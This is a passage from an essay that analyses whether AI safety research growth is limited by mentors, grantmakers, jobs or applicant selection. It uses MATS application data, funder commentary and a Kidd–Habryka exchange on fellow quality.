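Kidd also reported that applications to mentor were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8-fold. At those rates, the number of fellow applicants per mentor applicant falls by about 18% a year. That ratio would rise if the number of juniors were growing faster than the number of people willing to supervise them.

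But someone willing to mentor may not be a senior researcher. MATS considers how much an applicant to mentor is likely to reduce the risk from AI through their research, what trusted experts think of that research, and how much research and mentoring the applicant has done. It also considers whether the applicant needs its help, since a professor may already have plenty of students. The people it turns down could therefore include beginners, good supervisors whose research MATS thinks is less important, and good supervisors who can find juniors elsewhere. MATS has not said how many of each it turns down.

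MATS is also still looking for mentors. Its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) lists headhunting them as part of the role, which would make little sense if enough of the right people were already applying. MATS seems to have plenty of people offering to supervise but too few of those it particularly wants. The advertisement also mentions limits on funding, office space, housing and research management, all of which affect how many fellows MATS can give each mentor.

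### Money waiting for someone to give it away

AI safety has unspent money, as the strong version predicts, but the funders holding it don't mainly blame a shortage of mentors. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that too few people can find and check projects to fund. Coefficient Giving expected to distribute about $1 billion for AI work that year from its main funding partner alone. He thought a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

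Supervision also limits grantmaker hiring. Muehlhauser wrote that new graduates often do the job well, but that his team can hire only a limited number before it needs more experienced managers.

Scott Alexander, a writer who sometimes helps another funder choose grants, named five organisations, including MATS, that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use. He asked how they could be short of money while a funder had more than it could give away. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several general reasons. An organisation may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or its additional work may be good but not good enough to fund. Coefficient Giving may also have funded it recently and lack the time to look again, or may have it in a queue.

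Where money is short because grantmaking is delayed, the underlying shortage is of grantmakers' time. A fellowship could lack the funds to accept good applicants because nobody the funder trusts has had time to study the fellowship's plans. Similarly, a capable mentor may have no fellows because nobody on a selection committee knows the mentor's work well enough to vouch for them. The scarce input may therefore be senior people whose judgement funders trust, rather than capable researchers' time in general.

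If hours are scarce, a programme should help its existing mentors save time, for example by hiring research managers. If trust is scarce, it should put more effort into finding out which of the people it turns down would be good mentors. MATS already does some of this when it assigns a fellow to a new mentor instead of assigning an eighth fellow to an experienced one.

The two explanations are hard to separate because a committee may be right to distrust the mentor applicants it rejects. If those applicants can't judge research well, the field is short of senior researchers. MATS could test this by accepting a few borderline mentor applicants at random and comparing their fellows' later work with that of other fellows.

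### Jobs and selective hiring

The best evidence for the strong version comes from employers. In interviews MATS held in late 2025, organisations said they could not spare the time to train juniors, so they had to hire people who needed little supervision, typically experienced researchers who could set their own agenda. Ordinary academic references were little help, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Organisations relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, because a hiring mistake would use up supervision time they did not have.

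An employer with plenty of senior time but few posts would also be selective, though it might choose different people. Of the two juniors in the earlier 36-week comparison, it should hire the one with the higher net value. An employer short of senior time should instead hire the weaker but more independent one, who produced more per senior hour. But an experienced researcher with their own agenda would beat both juniors on either measure, so employers' preference for such people is compatible with either shortage. The main reason to think supervision is the limit is that employers say it is.

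In some places, the number of posts was clearly the limit. The interviews covered large organisations where headcount rules prevented hiring, as well as AI companies that mostly hire internally for jobs building safety measures into products. These companies prefer engineers who already know their systems, so more mentoring in a fellowship would not open many of those jobs to outsiders.

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong. In his reply to Kidd, he took a different view of large employers. He argued that they "can consume tons of talent", so anyone who simply wanted the field to grow could join one, although he thought the results would often be bad. He and the interviewees may have had different organisations in mind.

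Kidd estimated that the number of people working in AI safety research was growing 1.25-fold a year, much more slowly than applications to MATS, and he blamed the gap on a shortage of training programmes and founders. A lack of mentors, money or jobs could produce the same gap, so his figures don't show which of them sets the limit. Applications can also rise because the same people apply more often, and that part of the gap would not reflect a shortage.

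### Choosing fellows who need less help

If supervision is scarce, a programme can try to admit people who need little of it. Whether this works depends on how much an application reveals about the applicant's later research. MATS (2026) studied that relationship in May, using data from five rounds.

Software now does much of the early selection. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. An AI model screened them and scored the materials of those who passed. After these early stages, 804 applicants remained for mentors to review, so mentors did not have to review almost two-thirds of the applicants. Mentors ranked 189 of the 804, and 126 of those received offers. The other 63 went on a waiting list, so a lack of suitable applicants did not limit the round.

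Applications only weakly predict how mentors will later rate a fellow. In the three rounds from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026, the information in them explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. MATS summarizes this as at most about 25%, which is close to the average but lower than two of the three figures. If ratings follow a bell curve, 25% means that, of two fellows picked at random, the one with the stronger application would get the higher rating about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. At 8% it would be 59% of the time, and at 34% about 70%.

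The programming test that MATS buys from an outside company did worse. Its scores predicted admission fairly well, with a randomly chosen successful applicant outscoring a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. But among people who became fellows, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings in any of the three rounds. MATS concludes that it should give the test less weight or drop it.

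The evidence doesn't justify ignoring coding scores in admissions, because only people who were admitted have ratings. Someone admitted with a poor coding score probably had other strengths that compensated. Fellows with high and low scores could then do equally well, even if coding ability matters a great deal among applicants as a whole. Many fellows also have the same score. In winter 2023–24, 40% of those MATS accepted had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. The finding is a good reason not to prefer an excellent coder to a good one, but it doesn't justify admitting people who can't code.

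A trusted reference, the signal employers value most, also looks weaker in this analysis than they might expect. Applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation were more likely to get in, but the link with their later ratings was modest and mostly explained by other parts of the application. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) could study ratings for only one round, and it compared kinds of referee, not what the referees wrote. A detailed account from someone who had supervised the applicant might be much more informative.

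The ratings are a poor measure of whether selection saves supervision time. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) lists skill in the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims as what mentors assess, but not how many hours of supervision the fellow needed. A fellow rated 9 may have taken one hour of the mentor's time a week or five. If MATS also asked mentors for the hours, it could look for applicants who do good work with little help, the kind a programme short of mentors most needs.

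### Shorter trials and longer observation

Applications predict so little that employers would like to watch people work. Some people MATS interviewed suggested four-week trials used only for hiring. They expected to assess four or five times as many candidates this way, but to get less research done. A twelve-week fellowship has time for three such trials, so the rest of the increase would have to come from taking more people at once.

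Short trials use more senior time unless they take less work to set up. In the break-even example, one twelve-week placement takes 56 senior hours, 20 of them one-off. Three successive four-week trials take 96, because the senior has to select a candidate and scope a project three times. The extra 40 hours let the senior try out two more people. If this led to a hire who needed one hour less supervision a week, the senior would recover the time in 40 weeks. With a standard task for everyone, the one-off work might fall to five hours per person and the total for three trials to 51. But a candidate given a ready-made task doesn't have to choose a good problem, which is a large part of working independently.

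Other interviewees wanted longer than the three months of a typical fellowship. In Open Philanthropy's 2018 trial, staff usually needed about two months to judge an analyst, so four weeks also seems short by that measure. A month may be enough to rule people out, but probably not to show that someone can lead a project.

The MATS extension already gives mentors more time to assess fellows. A fellow who stays for all of it has worked with the same mentor for nine to fifteen months, and the mentor doesn't have to repeat the selection process. The mentor learns what the fellow can do, but the next employer still has to find out. Interviewees therefore asked for a standard written evaluation from each mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

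This would take little senior time, but separate scores might add less than employers hope. MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation in mentors' ratings, so a mentor who thinks well of a fellow tends to score them highly on everything. Mentors could help employers more by reporting facts, such as who chose the decisive experiment and how often the mentor had to change the fellow's plan.

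### Have MATS fellows improved?

If selection worked well, fellows should have improved as MATS received more applications. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that MATS's standard had risen with every round for four years. Habryka replied that it was "very very obvious" to him that the median fellow had been getting worse. He also made the claim that half the fellows in recent rounds could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival.

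Kidd pointed to the falling acceptance rate and said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all consistently improved. Habryka did not think the acceptance rate helped. He worried that as a field gains prestige, it attracts people who learn to look good on whatever it measures, and many such applicants would also lower the rate. He guessed that ratings had risen because MATS had taken on more mentors who wanted only machine learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct, but saw it as "a feature, not a bug".

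Habryka and Kidd partly disagree about what makes a good fellow. Habryka allowed that the newer fellows might be better at machine learning, but considered them worse contributors to the field. Kidd rejected the claim that half of them could not explain the risk. He thought that fellows now spent more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than they had three years earlier, and he called this a good thing. He added that most of the technical mentors Habryka rated highly seemed to believe that people can learn strategy and research taste on the job. Habryka agreed that they often can, but was pessimistic about recruiting people who did not seem to care deeply about the risk.

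The May 2026 analysis undermines some of Kidd's evidence. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four rounds from summer 2024 to winter 2026, so they did not rise steadily. Higher coding scores are weak evidence if they don't predict how well fellows do. MATS concludes that the applicants limit quality more than the selection process does.

Flat ratings don't show that Habryka is right either. Mentors may compare fellows with others in the same round, in which case the average would hardly change even if everyone improved. Habryka's complaint is that fellows have become more skilled but understand the purpose of the work less. Scores for knowledge of AI safety are a poor test of this because they rise and fall with scores for skill.

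The fellow who attended in both 2023 and 2025 thought the quality of fellows had declined slightly. In their view, the 2023 round had more very impressive people but also more "very incompetent" ones. If that is typical, MATS has become better at avoiding fellows who waste a mentor's time, but is finding fewer exceptional ones. That would save supervision time, but the field could still be worse off if a few exceptional people produce most of the value. Another commenter suggested that quality declined because the first rounds could draw on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and most of them have now taken part.

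MATS may already have the material for a better test. In winter 2023–24 every fellow had to write a research plan explaining which danger the project addressed and how it would help, and ten former fellows graded the plans. If MATS has kept plans from several rounds, it could remove the names and dates, shuffle the plans and have a new group of former fellows grade them all, which would take no mentor time.
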